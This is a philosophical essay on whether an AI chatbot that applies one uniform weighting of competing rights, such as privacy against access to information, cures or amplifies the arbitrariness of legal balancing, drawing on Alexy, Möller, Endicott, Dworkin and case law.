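# Uniform Application at Scale: Does It Cure or Amplify the Arbitrariness of Rights Balancing by AI?

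## Rights balancing and the charge that it is arbitrary

Balancing means resolving a conflict between rights or interests by judging which weighs more in the case at hand. For example, a newspaper's freedom to report may conflict with a family's privacy, or a congregation's right to assemble with public health. Constitutions and human rights treaties often protect both sides without ranking them, so someone, usually a judge, has to decide which gives way. Critics have long complained that the judge's decision is arbitrary because nothing in the law fixes how much each right weighs.

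The charge of arbitrariness now applies to AI systems too. A chatbot that decides whether to reveal something about a person resolves the same kind of conflict between rights, and does so for far more people than any court does. A *weighting* is the relative importance a decision-maker gives to competing rights, whether written down or only shown in its decisions. If the chatbot applied a single weighting, like cases would end alike, which no bench of judges can promise. But one contestable weighting would also replace the judgments of many judges who differ, correct one another and face appeal. Whether that cures the arbitrariness or amplifies it depends on what critics of balancing object to.

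### The proportionality test

Courts usually balance as the last step of a longer procedure, the proportionality test. Lawyers generally date the test's arrival in constitutional rights law to a 1958 judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court about pharmacies. The legal theorist Kai Möller, who defends the test against its critics, sets out its four stages in *Proportionality* (2012). A British policy of dismissing gay soldiers, which the European Court of Human Rights found to violate the right to private life, can illustrate them.

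1. Legitimate aim. The government must pursue something it is entitled to pursue. Keeping up the army's morale and fighting power qualifies, while expressing disapproval of homosexuality does not.
2. Suitability. The measure must advance the aim, at least a little.
3. Necessity. There must be no gentler measure that would work equally well. In the soldiers' case the alternative was a code of conduct.
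4. Balancing. The burden on the person whose right is at stake must not be out of proportion to the gain.

The early stages of the test rule out interferences that gain nothing. If a measure does nothing for its aim, the right and the aim do not clash. If a milder measure would achieve just as much, the two may well clash, but the government can reach its aim while restricting the right less. Real policies rarely fail these stages so clearly. Möller concedes, for example, that a code of conduct would probably not have prevented friction as thoroughly as dismissing every gay soldier did. German courts pass such a case on to the balancing stage, while Canadian courts tend to settle it under necessity. Stavros Tsakyrakis, one of the critics Möller answers, concludes that the test usually comes down to balancing.

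In *The Rule of Law Sold Short*, Stacey retells an example from the Israeli jurist Aharon Barak that shows why the last stage cannot simply be dropped. Shooting an apple thief may be the only way to stop the theft. The shooting would then pass the first three stages, because it has a legitimate aim, it works, and nothing gentler would do. Whether anyone may shoot a person over apples is a moral question that arises only at the fourth stage. Some theorists would rather avoid that stage. David Beatty, for one, prefers a version of the test that ends with the search for the least restrictive means. Judges would then not have to answer the moral question, but the thief would have little protection.

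### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy has tried to show that the awkward part has a rational structure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, starts from a rule that he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. In its simplest form the rule becomes a fraction:

W = I₁ / I₂

Here I₁ is the intensity of the interference with one right, I₂ is the importance of satisfying the competing right, and W is the weight of the first right in this case. Alexy grades I₁ and I₂ as light, moderate or serious, which he assigns the values 1, 2 and 4. The first right prevails if W is above 1, and the competing right prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, there is a stalemate and balancing does not decide the case. I₂ also measures a harm, because the importance of satisfying the competing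 right is the damage it would suffer if the first right were left alone. The fraction therefore compares an actual harm to one right with a hypothetical harm to the other.

Suppose a user gives a chatbot the full name of a plumber, a private person, and asks whether he has a criminal record. A court convicted him of theft eighteen years ago, and a short newspaper report of the case is still online. Answering would interfere with the plumber's privacy, while refusing would interfere with the user's access to information. Assume the harm from refusing is moderate, because the user is about to let him into the house and has a fair but not pressing interest in knowing.

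| Interference with privacy | Importance of access | W | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (serious) | 2 (moderate) | 4/2 = 2 | Privacy wins and the chatbot refuses |
| 2 (moderate) | 2 (moderate) | 2/2 = 1 | Stalemate |
| 1 (light) | 2 (moderate) | 1/2 | Access to information wins and the chatbot answers |

The facts and the formula are the same in every row. Only the grade for privacy changes, and each grade can be defended. The interference looks serious if one considers that the man has lived honestly for eighteen years and could lose his trade over the answer. It looks light if one considers that the report is already public and any search engine will find it. Someone who gives weight to both considerations would call it moderate. The result depends on which grade is entered into the formula. Alexy acknowledges that the formula's real premises are judgments, not numbers, and that the formula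 contributes nothing directly to justifying their content.

The outcome of a German case that Alexy analyses depended on grades in this way. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, a 4 on Alexy's scale. "Born Murderer" belonged to a running joke that gave several people silly surnames at birth, so the Court rated the injury to the officer as moderate at most, and the magazine won on that point. The Court rated "cripple" as a serious breach of his personality right and let that part of the award stand. On the simple scale this is 4 against 4, a stalemate, which fits the Court's cautious statement that it could "see no flaw" in the lower court's balancing.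 Alexy grants that one can argue about whether "born Murderer" was no worse than moderate, and a rating of serious would have turned the magazine's clear win on that point into a tie.

The complete formula multiplies each side by two further factors. One is the right's abstract weight, such as life counting for more than general freedom of action whatever the circumstances. The other is the reliability of the factual assumptions, which Alexy scores at 1, ½ or ¼. In the plumber's stalemate, it may be certain that an answer would expose him but merely plausible that the user needs it to stay safe. The value of access then drops from 2 to 1 and the quotient rises to 2, so privacy wins, but only because of a further judgment about how reliable the factual assumptions are.

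The formula can also be used to work back from a decision to the weights behind it. When the Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis products, it called the legislature's factual assumptions "maintainable", which scores ½. Even if protecting public health scored the full 4, that side of the fraction would come to 2. The Court must therefore have regarded the interference with personal liberty as moderate at most. An outsider can thus infer a weighting from decisions alone, which is useful when decision-makers publish no grades.

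### Is there anything to weigh with?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes as his chief opponent, holds that there are no rational standards for weighing, so it proceeds "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink likewise thinks that balancing is ultimately a matter of subjective evaluation. Two objections underlie such remarks, and they are easy to confuse.

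One is that the values are *incommensurable*, meaning they share no common measure on which one could be shown to outweigh the other. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Francisco Urbina, whose book-length attack on proportionality Stacey reviews, holds that balancing makes no more sense than ranking a great deal of happiness against a few tins of blue paint. The plumber's 4 represents a man's livelihood and standing, and the customer's 2 represents a stranger's knowledge, even though the numbers look like quantities of the same thing.

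Alexy replies that judges compare how much each consideration matters from the point of view of the constitution, not the considerations themselves. Anyone who argues about what the constitution requires already shares that point of view. This is a decent answer for a constitutional court, but it works poorly for a chatbot, which serves users in many countries under different privacy laws. The chatbot's developer would have to choose a point of view and defend that choice before defending any grade.

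The other objection is that the question is *indeterminate*, meaning that the law and the available reasons do not fix one right answer. Lack of a common measure does not by itself make a question indeterminate. In *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, Ríos Carrillo gives the example of two drifting clouds. Nobody on the ground can measure either, but anyone can see that a cloud about the size of a house is bigger than one about the size of a car. Doubt arises when the clouds are close in size.

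In *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott distinguishes radical from vague incommensurability. In the radical kind, one consideration is not weighed against the other at all. For example, torture is absolutely prohibited, so no amount of public benefit can justify it. In the vague kind, two considerations can be compared in clear cases but not in some of the cases in between. Endicott gives the example of a turquoise patch beside a navy one. It may be wrong to call either of them bluer, and also wrong to call them equally blue, but the turquoise would clearly become the less blue of the two if someone kept adding green to it.

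Endicott's legal example, as Ríos Carrillo presents it, is a British immigration rule that refused marriage visas unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to deter forced marriages, but the rule also delayed young couples who had married freely. The rule would plainly have been proportionate if it had stopped a great many forced marriages and hardly troubled anyone else, and plainly disproportionate if it had stopped almost none. Between those extremes, a judge could know every fact and still lack a conclusive reason for either verdict.

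Radical incommensurability would make the result in every row of the plumber's table arbitrary, including the rows with a winner, whereas vague incommensurability affects only a middle band between the clear cases. The vague kind seems to describe conflicts between privacy and information better, because there are clear cases at both ends. A bored stranger has no claim to a stalking victim's new address, and a voter has a strong claim to know about a candidate's conviction for bribery. Most of what follows about arbitrariness therefore concerns the middle band, though its edges are blurred and people will disagree about which cases fall inside it.

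Endicott defends judges' power to "balance the unbalanceable", in the phrase that Ríos Carrillo quotes. He argues that this power need not be arbitrary in the sense that offends the rule of law if there are good legal purposes for giving it to judges. His argument rests on the office of the judge, so a software company would need a different defence.

Möller thinks the critics have taken a metaphor too literally. To balance can mean to measure costs against benefits, but it can also mean to make a moral argument, considering everything relevant, about which interest should take priority. Even a common measure would not settle the matter, since killing one healthy person to give organs to five others would be wrong even though it would save more lives. In the dispute over night flights at Heathrow airport, Möller argues, the economic gain would easily have outweighed the disturbed sleep of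 a fairly small number of residents on a cost-benefit count. Yet the European Court of Human Rights found the case hard. A first panel sided with the residents, and the Grand Chamber then sided with the government. The judges were arguing about how much noise some people may impose on others for money. In a later rejoinder to Urbina, *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication* (2014), Möller describes striking a balance between privacy and security as developing a moral argument about how much of each to protect.

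If reason could not choose between options whenever more than one criterion is in play, as the critic Grégoire Webber suggests, then almost every policy would be a bare choice, and a legislature could hardly ever make a mistake. Möller therefore asks critics to show where such deep incommensurability holds, instead of assuming it everywhere. His argument seems fair, and it refutes the idea that balancing is meaningless. It is less help to someone who wants to predict how a case will end. In the Heathrow case, Möller's own example, two panels of the same court reasoned their way to opposite results.

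Urbina presses this point. In Stacey's account, Urbina argues that proportionality can avoid the incommensurability objection by becoming open moral reasoning, but only by giving up the predictability that people expect of law. The more the test guides the judge, the less room it leaves for moral argument, and vice versa. Stacey answers that a constitution's founding principles constrain moral reasoning and make it about as predictable as other legal interpretation. That may be so, but other legal interpretation is not very predictable in hard cases.

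Ríos Carrillo takes a different approach, borrowing from the philosopher Ruth Chang. To the three usual relations of better, worse and equal, Chang adds a fourth, *parity*, in which two options differ in value without the difference favouring either. Mozart is more creative than a hack painter, so a composer and a painter can be compared. If the painter improves in tiny steps until he is as good as Picasso, it is hard to believe that any one step made the comparison impossible, so Mozart and Picasso must be comparable as well. They are on a par because neither is more creative, yet they are not equal, since a slightly better Picasso would not thereby be more creative than Mozart.

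In the plumber's case, the weight formula produces a tie at 2 against 2. If the options were truly equal, a judge could toss a coin without regret. If they are on a par, the judge has to exercise reason in one of the two ways Chang describes. The judge can *commit* to an outcome, putting their will behind it and so creating a reason for it, or *drift* into one because of an existing consideration, such as coherence with earlier law. Ríos Carrillo adds that parity can occur even where the formula produces a winner, because grades measure how much of a right is at stake but not what kind of interference it is. For example, a tiny inheritance tax may be a light burden on property, but some people will still find it insulting.

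Parity explains how balancing can be rational, but it also means that two judges can look at the same facts, make no mistake and commit in opposite directions. Ríos Carrillo sees that this leaves open who should have the authority to commit. He sketches a division of that authority between courts and legislatures, but an AI developer is neither.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Someone who calls a decision arbitrary may be making any of three complaints, and the plumber's case can illustrate each.

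- *Arbitrary for want of reasons*: the decision rests on a weighting that no sufficient reason favours over its rivals. The chatbot refuses because it grades the plumber's privacy at 4, and nobody can say why 4 is better than 2.
- *Arbitrary by unequal treatment*: the result depends on who decides, so like cases end differently. Two customers ask about the same plumber, and one chatbot answers while another refuses.
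- *Arbitrary for want of review*: the decision comes without reasons or procedures by which the person affected could contest it. The chatbot tells the customer, and the plumber never finds out and has nobody to complain to.

Habermas objects that balancing lacks reasons. Urbina, who wants legal rules "applied equally to those in the same situation", as Stacey quotes him, is worried at least partly about unequal treatment. Alexy answers Habermas by pointing out that courts argue for their gradings in public. This is a good reply about review, because a losing party can attack a public argument. It is a weaker reply about the lack of reasons, because one judge can write a careful opinion for grade 4 and another an equally careful one for grade 2 without either giving a sufficient reason to prefer one grade over the other.

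Each complaint can therefore be true without the others. A judge who always grades privacy at 4 but cannot justify that grade treats everyone alike using an unsupported weighting. A tribunal may hear every appeal patiently and still reach decisions that depend on the temperament of whoever sits that day. A secret panel might have excellent reasons that the plumber never sees.

### How a chatbot comes to balance

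A chatbot's weighting comes from training, not from developers programming Alexy's fraction into it. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. If the raters mostly prefer a polite refusal when someone asks about a private person's past, the model learns to refuse. The raters have in effect graded privacy, though none of them wrote down a number or had this plumber in mind.

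Other methods start from written principles. In *Can AI Agents Be Aligned with Human Rights?*, Vazquez Llorente, Javed and Prabhakaran (2026), who work at Google, describe "constitutional" training and reinforcement learning from AI feedback as ways of rewarding a model for outputs that fit a given rule or statement. They also ran a small experiment on how the choice of principles matters, in which two lightweight models judged 100 simulated failures by AI agents under two sets of principles. One set drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the other compiled safety rules from 8 government policies and 16 corporate guidelines.

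In one scenario, an AI patent assistant overlooks a description in a Japanese manual and wrongly concludes that a new surgical suture is patentable. The judging models caught the mistake under both sets of principles. Under the compiled safety rules, they recommended adding disclaimers and referring the user to a patent attorney. Under the human rights principles, they warned that a patent could keep an affordable medical device from the public and suggested options such as humanitarian licensing. The written principles changed whose interests the models considered, a step that comes before weighing those interests. The experiment used the models only as judges and retrained none of them, so it leaves open how firmly a trained model would hold to either outlook.

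Vazquez Llorente and colleagues offer no rule for clashes between rights. They list the problem as future research, observe that legal cultures set different priorities, and propose conflict-resolution rules that would stop agents from balancing on their own and refer them to case law or to frameworks suited to the local culture. Until such rules exist, a list of rights does not settle the plumber's case, because the Universal Declaration protects both privacy and the freedom to seek information. The model will still answer or refuse, and its weighting will show only in what it does. Researchers who measure how language models trade rights against each other infer the weighting from the answers, much as Alexy did with the cannabis judgment.

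OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that its models reach more than one billion active users, CTV News reported. In August, both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had more than a billion monthly users, according to Qué!'s *ChatGPT y Gemini superan los mil millones de usuarios* (2026). By 2 November, an OpenAI product lead put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, as relayed by the investment research firm Sacra. Most of these users' requests don't involve a conflict between rights. But if only one weekly user in ten thousand asked about a private person's past, ChatGPT alone would have to settle about 120,000 such conflicts every week.

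If an AI system settled every conflict between rights by the same weighting, which kind of arbitrariness would that affect: the lack of reasons, the unequal treatment or the lack of review?

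## What treating like cases alike requires and what it leaves open

Unequal treatment is the kind of arbitrariness that a single weighting looks best placed to cure. In steps, the argument for uniformity is short:

1. Unequal treatment of like cases wrongs the person who comes off worse.
2. Balancing by many judges produces unequal treatment of this kind.
3. A single weighting removes it.
4. So a single weighting makes balancing less arbitrary.

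Premise 2 is an empirical claim. The Heathrow litigation shows that two panels of one court can reach opposite results, but not how often this happens. Premises 1 and 3 need qualifying, though they sound like truisms.

### Who has a complaint

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that justice is a kind of equality, and that people quarrel when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. Who counts as equal depends on what is being shared. In the *Politics* he says that the best flutes should go to the best players, whatever their birth. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that "treat like cases alike" is an empty form until someone says which likenesses matter. A law that bars one race from public parks is unjust, but Hart observes that officials can still administer it justly in a thin sense, by punishing only people who broke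 it and only after a fair trial. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer calls the maxim largely a useless tautology unless it comes with a criterion of likeness.

Lawyers also tend to confuse the maxim with other ideas. Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, separates it from reasoning by analogy and from the value of coherence. On its own, the maxim has a rather narrow use. Where the reasons already fix an answer, a judge who follows them will decide two like cases the same way without thinking about equality. A plumber who loses a case he should have won can complain about the mistake even if nobody else has ever been in his position. Equality adds something only where the reasons don't settle the answer. If two plumbers with identical histories fall in the middle band, and one judge exposes the first while another protects the second, neither judge has made a mistake.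 Yet the first plumber seems to have a real grievance, because he may lose his trade over which judge was on duty and nobody can give him a reason for the difference.

*Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, by the American constitutional lawyer David Strauss (2002), asks whether the premise holds. The question is fair because legal systems tolerate a good deal of unlike treatment. A driver whom the police stop for speeding cannot escape the fine by pointing out that other speeding drivers were not stopped. American states have different rules on sealing criminal records, so the same old conviction can be secret in one state and public in another. Two newspapers may disagree about whether to print a man's name, and if one prints it, he has no claim against either merely because they differ.

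The newspaper example suggests that premise 1 needs a qualification, because a complaint about inequality requires someone who owes both people equal treatment. Judges in one country all act for the same state, so a litigant can hold the state responsible for differences between their rulings. Rival AI companies do not act for a shared authority. If one company's chatbot names the plumber and another's does not, the case looks more like the two newspapers than the two judges. The premise applies more naturally to a single company whose product gives two users different answers.

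Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known account of why a state owes its citizens consistency. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he asks why legislatures do not settle moral disputes by giving each side part of what it wants. A parliament divided over abortion could permit it for women born in even years and forbid it for women born in odd ones. Nearly everyone rejects such "checkerboard" laws, as Dworkin calls them, but neither fairness nor justice obviously condemns them. Each camp gets its share of the result, and someone who thinks a ban unjust should prefer a law that spares half the women to one that spares none. Dworkin explains the rejection by a further ideal, *integrity*, which requires a state to act on one coherent set of principles towards everybody.

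Integrity requires more than uniform application. Judges who grade privacy differently produce a kind of checkerboard by accident, because the result depends on the judge as it depends on the year of birth under the abortion statute, and this seems to favour the single weighting. The abortion statute is itself a single rule, though, and officials could apply it to every woman in the country without one inconsistent decision. Its fault is that no principle connects the year of birth with the right. A chatbot's weighting can have the same fault. If the people who rated its answers happened to be protective about old thefts and relaxed about old frauds, the model may refuse every question about old thefts and answer every question about old frauds, with no principle behind the difference.

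The requirement to treat like cases alike may also be too strict. According to *Is there Value in Inconsistency?* (Engel and Daston, 2006), compromise is often possible only if each side breaches its principles, and laws often combine incommensurable elements because interest groups would not otherwise agree. Many people who vote for a time limit on abortion are making this kind of compromise, and hardly anyone finds the limit as objectionable as the birthday rule.

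### Is it better to be wrong every time?

Suppose the right answer in a certain kind of case is clearly to keep an old conviction private. Human judges get it wrong three times in ten, so they expose 300 out of a thousand people. A chatbot with a bad weighting exposes all thousand. This removes the inequality, but it harms 700 more people and does nothing for the original 300. Philosophers call this levelling down. Any thin justice in Hart's evenly administered park ban seems too slight to make up for the harm to 700 more people.

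Perry (2023) defends precedent with a more careful argument for consistency. Perry holds that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly, and that a court is generally as likely to be right about the present case as it was about an earlier one like it. Following the earlier decision then does not reduce accuracy and may increase fairness.

Suppose a court decides a certain kind of case correctly seven times in ten, and two like cases come before it.

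| | Both right | One right, one wrong | Both wrong | Average number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court decides each case afresh | 49% | 42% | 9% | 1.4 |
| The court repeats its first answer | 70% | 0% | 30% | 1.4 |

Repetition doesn't change the average, and it makes it much more likely that both people get what the law owes them. That is a good argument for a court following its own past decisions. But it more than triples the chance that neither does, and if the court kept repeating itself, every later case would have the same outcome as the first. Perry's argument also depends on the later decision-maker being no better informed than the earlier one. A developer who has since learned what the exposures did to people could not use that argument to justify repeating them.

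Conflicts between rights add a complication, because a mistake can harm the person on either side. When judges err in different directions, some plumbers lose who should have won, and so do some customers. A machine that gives privacy too little weight makes all its mistakes against people like the plumber. So where there is a right answer, inconsistent judges who often reach it are better than a machine that always misses it. Uniformity is most attractive in the middle band, where there is no right answer.

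### The weighting decides which cases are alike

Grant (2014), in *Judging Without Scales*, a thesis on incommensurable values in legal reasoning, recounts the philosopher John Mackie's puzzle about whether Peter is more like his brother James or his brother John. Peter may resemble James in some ways and John in others, and there may be no objective reason to give more weight to one set of resemblances. Mackie used the puzzle to attack Dworkin's belief that hard cases have right answers. It also challenges premise 3, because likeness between cases depends on weights in the same way.

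Suppose the plumber with the eighteen-year-old theft conviction stole from a shop. A second plumber is the same in every respect except that he stole from a customer's house while mending the boiler. Is the second case like the first?

One possible weighting puts most weight on the eighteen honest years, which both men have behind them. Another puts most weight on whether the offence had to do with the work the man now offers to the public. On that view a theft on the job belongs to his business record, so revealing it intrudes only lightly on his private life. With the customer's interest fixed at moderate, or 2 on Alexy's scale, the results are these:

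| What carries most weight | Theft from a shop | Theft from a customer's house |
|---|---|---|
| The years since the conviction | 4/2 = 2, refuse | 4/2 = 2, refuse |
| The offence's bearing on the trade | 4/2 = 2, refuse | 1/2, answer |

Both weightings protect the first plumber. The first weighting treats the second man's case as like his and protects him too, while the second treats it as different and does not. A chatbot could apply either weighting a million times without error. Under the first weighting, the second man's customer would object that the chatbot treats a shoplifter the same as a man who stole from people who had let him into their house. Under the second, the man himself would object that he has been honest for just as long as his colleague. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment cannot settle the argument, because the man and his customer disagree about what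 makes cases alike.

Real courts face the same difficulty. Petersen (2020), in *Alexy and the "German" Model of Proportionality*, describes the *Lebach* case of 1973, in which a public broadcaster wanted to show a documentary about a crime and a man convicted of it objected. The German Constitutional Court found the broadcast disproportionate because the film allowed viewers to identify him and would have aired around the time of his release from prison, making his return to society harder. A court that gave no weight to that return would have seen no relevant difference between a broadcast at that time and one during the trial.

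Premise 3 is therefore true in a modest sense. If two customers ask about the same plumber in the same circumstances, nobody needs a theory of likeness to see that their cases are alike. A single weighting will treat them alike, provided the model applies it. Once the facts differ, the weighting itself determines which cases count as alike, so it can hardly fail to treat like cases alike. Even a weighting that protected only plumbers whose surnames begin with M would meet that requirement. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that a system of precedent counts unlike cases as alike in order to serve other goals.

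Even the choice of numbers can decide cases. Petersen objects that nothing favours Alexy's values of 1, 2 and 4 over, say, 1, 10 and 15. *On Apples and Oranges. Comment on Niels Petersen*, by Borowski, had answered an earlier version of this objection. Borowski argues that deciding a case requires knowing only which side weighs more, not by how much, and that a three-step scale is nearly as easy to justify as a plain ranking. This is right for the simple fraction, where any rising scale picks the same winner, but not when Alexy's factor for the reliability of the facts is included. Suppose exposure would harm the plumber seriously but this harm is merely plausible, which scores ½, while the customer's interest is moderate and certain.

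| Values for light, moderate and serious | Privacy | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 × ½ = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | Stalemate |
| 1, 10, 15 | 15 × ½ = 7.5 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Access wins |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 × ½ = 4.5 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Privacy wins |

Everyone here agrees about the facts and the grades. A developer could apply any of the three scales to every user, and the people who lost could still ask why the developer chose that scale.

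### Consistency with earlier decisions

A weighting may gain some support from fitting with other decisions. The closest idea in Petersen's *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* is *definitional balancing*, in which a court weighs the competing values once, at a general level, and lays down a rule for later cases. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court weighed the reputation of public officials against open debate. It held that an official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving "actual malice", meaning roughly that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. Later courts could apply the rule without weighing the values again.

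Petersen expects the patterns to become more stable as a legal system gains experience with such conflicts. Rules let people predict how the law will treat them. Precedents also create a burden of argument, so a judge who treated an intrusion as serious last year has to explain why a similar one is moderate now. This constrains the judge, but Petersen does not suggest that it makes the original weights correct. Definitional balancing still compares incommensurable values, and its rules cover some cases they should not and leave out others they should cover.

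The German Constitutional Court faced this problem with the rules it drew from its pharmacy judgment. It ranked restrictions on a profession in three levels: rules about how to practise, required qualifications, and quotas that keep out even qualified people. Each level requires a stronger justification than the one before. But a rule about how to practise can transform a profession more than a required qualification does, and in such cases the Court has sometimes set its ranking aside. This gives the Court more flexibility at the expense of some of the predictability that the ranking was meant to provide.

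Borowski thinks that definitional balancing sacrifices too much for predictability, because a court that follows it strictly cannot correct a wrong result in an unusual case. Case-by-case balancing can be nearly as predictable if each decision reflects a coherent system of preferences among rights. General balancing then creates a presumption that holds in typical cases but not in atypical ones. For instance, a chatbot might presume against revealing convictions more than ten years old, but drop the presumption when a man convicted of embezzlement applies to be treasurer of a charity.

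Borowski's version helps defenders of uniform AI more than Petersen's does, because it shows that a single weighting need not be a single rigid rule. But it requires the decisions to form a coherent system. Courts try to build one by comparing new cases with old ones in their published reasons. A trained model can give steady answers without anyone having made such comparisons, so its steadiness is no evidence that its answers form a coherent system.

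Consistency can conflict with getting a case right. *Inconsistency in the Law* (Engel, 2004) treats consistency as one value among several, which lawyers should balance against the others by the principle of proportionality. Some philosophers have held instead that law which stops being consistent stops being law. Engel also distinguishes between the consistency of rules, outputs and outcomes, among other things. If the output is the chatbot's answer and the outcome is its effect, consistent outputs can have inconsistent outcomes. A refusal given to everyone may completely shield a plumber called John Smith but do almost nothing for one with a rare surname, whose conviction any search engine will bring up.

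The proportionality test can be applied to the uniform weighting itself. Equal treatment is a legitimate aim, and using one weighting for everybody advances it. Whether a uniform weighting is necessary is less certain, because a published guideline from which decision-makers may depart with reasons might achieve much of the same equality while handling unusual cases better. If the guideline would achieve less equality, someone must still judge whether the extra equality from a fixed weighting justifies the cases it gets wrong. The argument for uniformity therefore involves balancing, so someone who thinks that balancing has no rational standards cannot rely on uniformity to avoid that problem.

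German lawyers have had a related dispute about whether legislation must be consistent. The Constitutional Court has struck down statutes as inconsistent, and Rossi, in *Inconsistent Legislation*, notes that the consistency principle strengthens the Court's position as well as the rationality of the law. Mehrdad Payandeh would abandon the principle. He argues that the German constitution contains no general duty to enact only consistent laws, and that talk of consistency merely describes the weighing of competing interests that proportionality already requires. The same seems true of a chatbot, since an instruction to be consistent doesn't determine how much weight its developer should give the plumber's privacy.

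### Settling what reasons leave open

So the conclusion in step 4 follows only for unequal treatment, because applying a single weighting provides neither reasons nor review. A defender of uniformity can accept this and still make another argument, starting from the concession that no weighting is uniquely right.

It doesn't matter whether people drive on the left or the right, as long as everyone drives on the same side. Once the law has picked a side, each driver has a conclusive reason to keep to it. The choice was arbitrary, but it became a sound rule because someone had the authority to make it. Could a weighting of rights become sound in the same way?

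Grant argues that the middle band, in which either decision is reasonable, is wider than rough equality would suggest, because even a large improvement to one option may not make it the only correct one. The law's authority can sometimes give a conclusive reason to choose one option within that band. Grant adds that it cannot always do so, and that a new directive may even create incommensurable options where there were none.

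The longest example in the opening of Grant's thesis is *Evans v United Kingdom*. Natallie Evans and her partner had begun fertility treatment when doctors found precancerous tumours and had to remove her ovaries. The couple separated, and he withdrew his consent to the use of their frozen embryos. A 1990 British statute allowed either of them to withdraw consent at any time before implantation, so Evans could never have a genetic child. She argued that this violated her rights. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the statute. In its view, an absolute rule promoted certainty and avoided the "arbitrariness and inconsistency" of weighing incommensurable interests case by case. The dissenting judges thought that the interests could be weighed and that hers weighed more.

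The majority's reasoning is close to the best argument for a uniform chatbot. But Grant asks why, if a clear rule was needed here, courts still balance in so many other cases that look no easier to measure. The road analogy may also have limits. Drivers care much more about matching each other than about which side they drive on, and nobody's life goes worse because the law chose the left. In *Evans*, every possible rule had a loser. The same is true for the plumber and his customer, who have at least as much at stake in the content of the rule as in its uniformity.

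Even so, settling a question with a public rule has some benefits, such as letting people plan. A former offender who knows that his conviction will become private after ten years can decide where to live and what work to seek. People can't plan this way around a secret weighting, no matter how evenly a model applies it.

*Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An earlier decision has theoretical authority if the circumstances in which the court made it give good reason to think it correct. Precedent also has practical authority, which makes the decision count in law for more than its value as evidence. When several answers are equally open to reason, skill at finding the correct one cannot entitle anyone to choose among them. The chooser needs practical authority, which must come from a source other than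 that skill.

### Courts, legislatures and companies

Legislatures have the simplest claim to choose between incommensurable values. Petersen points out that they do so all the time, and that citizens who dislike the results can vote the majority out. But political majorities tend to neglect minorities, and well-organised lobbies get more than their share of attention, which is one reason to let courts review what legislatures decide. People with criminal records are an unpopular minority, so the plumber might have particular reason to want that review.

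Courts have a harder time explaining why their weighting should prevail over parliament's. Petersen (2014), in *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment*, notes that judges cannot enforce their own judgments against a government and depend on the public seeing them as neutral and bound by law. Petersen argues that a court must already have power before it can risk balancing, whereas critics often say that balancing gives judges power. He finds support in the record of the German Constitutional Court, which was very reluctant to overturn statutes on the ground of balancing for its first two and a half decades. It came to rely on balancing to do so only in the late 1970s, after its standing had grown. Borowski would build some deference into the weighing itself by counting the authority of an elected parliament as a further consideration in favour of its decision where the facts or values are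 uncertain.

An AI company's weighting of rights takes effect as soon as it releases a model and the model begins to answer. The company doesn't first have to earn acceptance over many years, as the Court did, though acceptance may matter later if users leave or governments intervene.

Consistency alone is unlikely to win that acceptance. In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) reviewed surveys on AI in legal work and concluded that acceptance falls as tasks involve more value judgment. In the surveys they cite, 79% of lawyers used such tools, mainly for work like research, while 96% of professionals thought that having AI represent clients in court "goes too far". These figures are only roughly comparable because the first measures use, the second measures approval, and the respondents differ. Acceptance also would not show that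 AI has the right to decide, since people can accept a decision-maker who lacks that right.

Grant examines authority based on knowledge, democracy and coordination, and a company can be tested against each. It may know more than a court about how users behave, but more knowledge would not settle cases in the middle band. It has no electorate, and although customers have some influence because they can switch to a rival, the plumber may never have used the product. On coordination, a legislature could bind every company's models, but a company can bind only its own. If one chatbot refuses to reveal the conviction and another reveals it, the customer will ask the second, so the plumber's privacy depends largely on the least protective product.

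The company's best reply is that it claims no authority over anyone. A newspaper editor decides whether to print a name, and people do not ask what entitles the editor to weigh privacy against the public's interest. Editors are free to decide within the law, and perhaps developers are too. This is a respectable defence of the company's conduct, but it does not support the argument from authority. Being free to make a choice does not give anyone else a reason to treat it as settling the question, so the plumber has no more reason to accept the chatbot's weighting than the editor's.

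A company can, however, rely on weightings set by a body with the authority to set them. Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 makes many convictions "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence, with exceptions for sensitive work such as jobs with children. No argument shows that any of these periods is exactly right, but Parliament chose them, and British voters can replace Parliament. A chatbot that followed them for British users would be applying a legitimate authority's weighting, much as Vazquez Llorente and colleagues propose when they suggest referring AI agents to case law and local frameworks. It would then need different weightings for users under other laws, so two customers who asked the same question about the same kind of plumber would get different answers depending on the country.

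## How much human decision-makers differ, and how much of the difference is error

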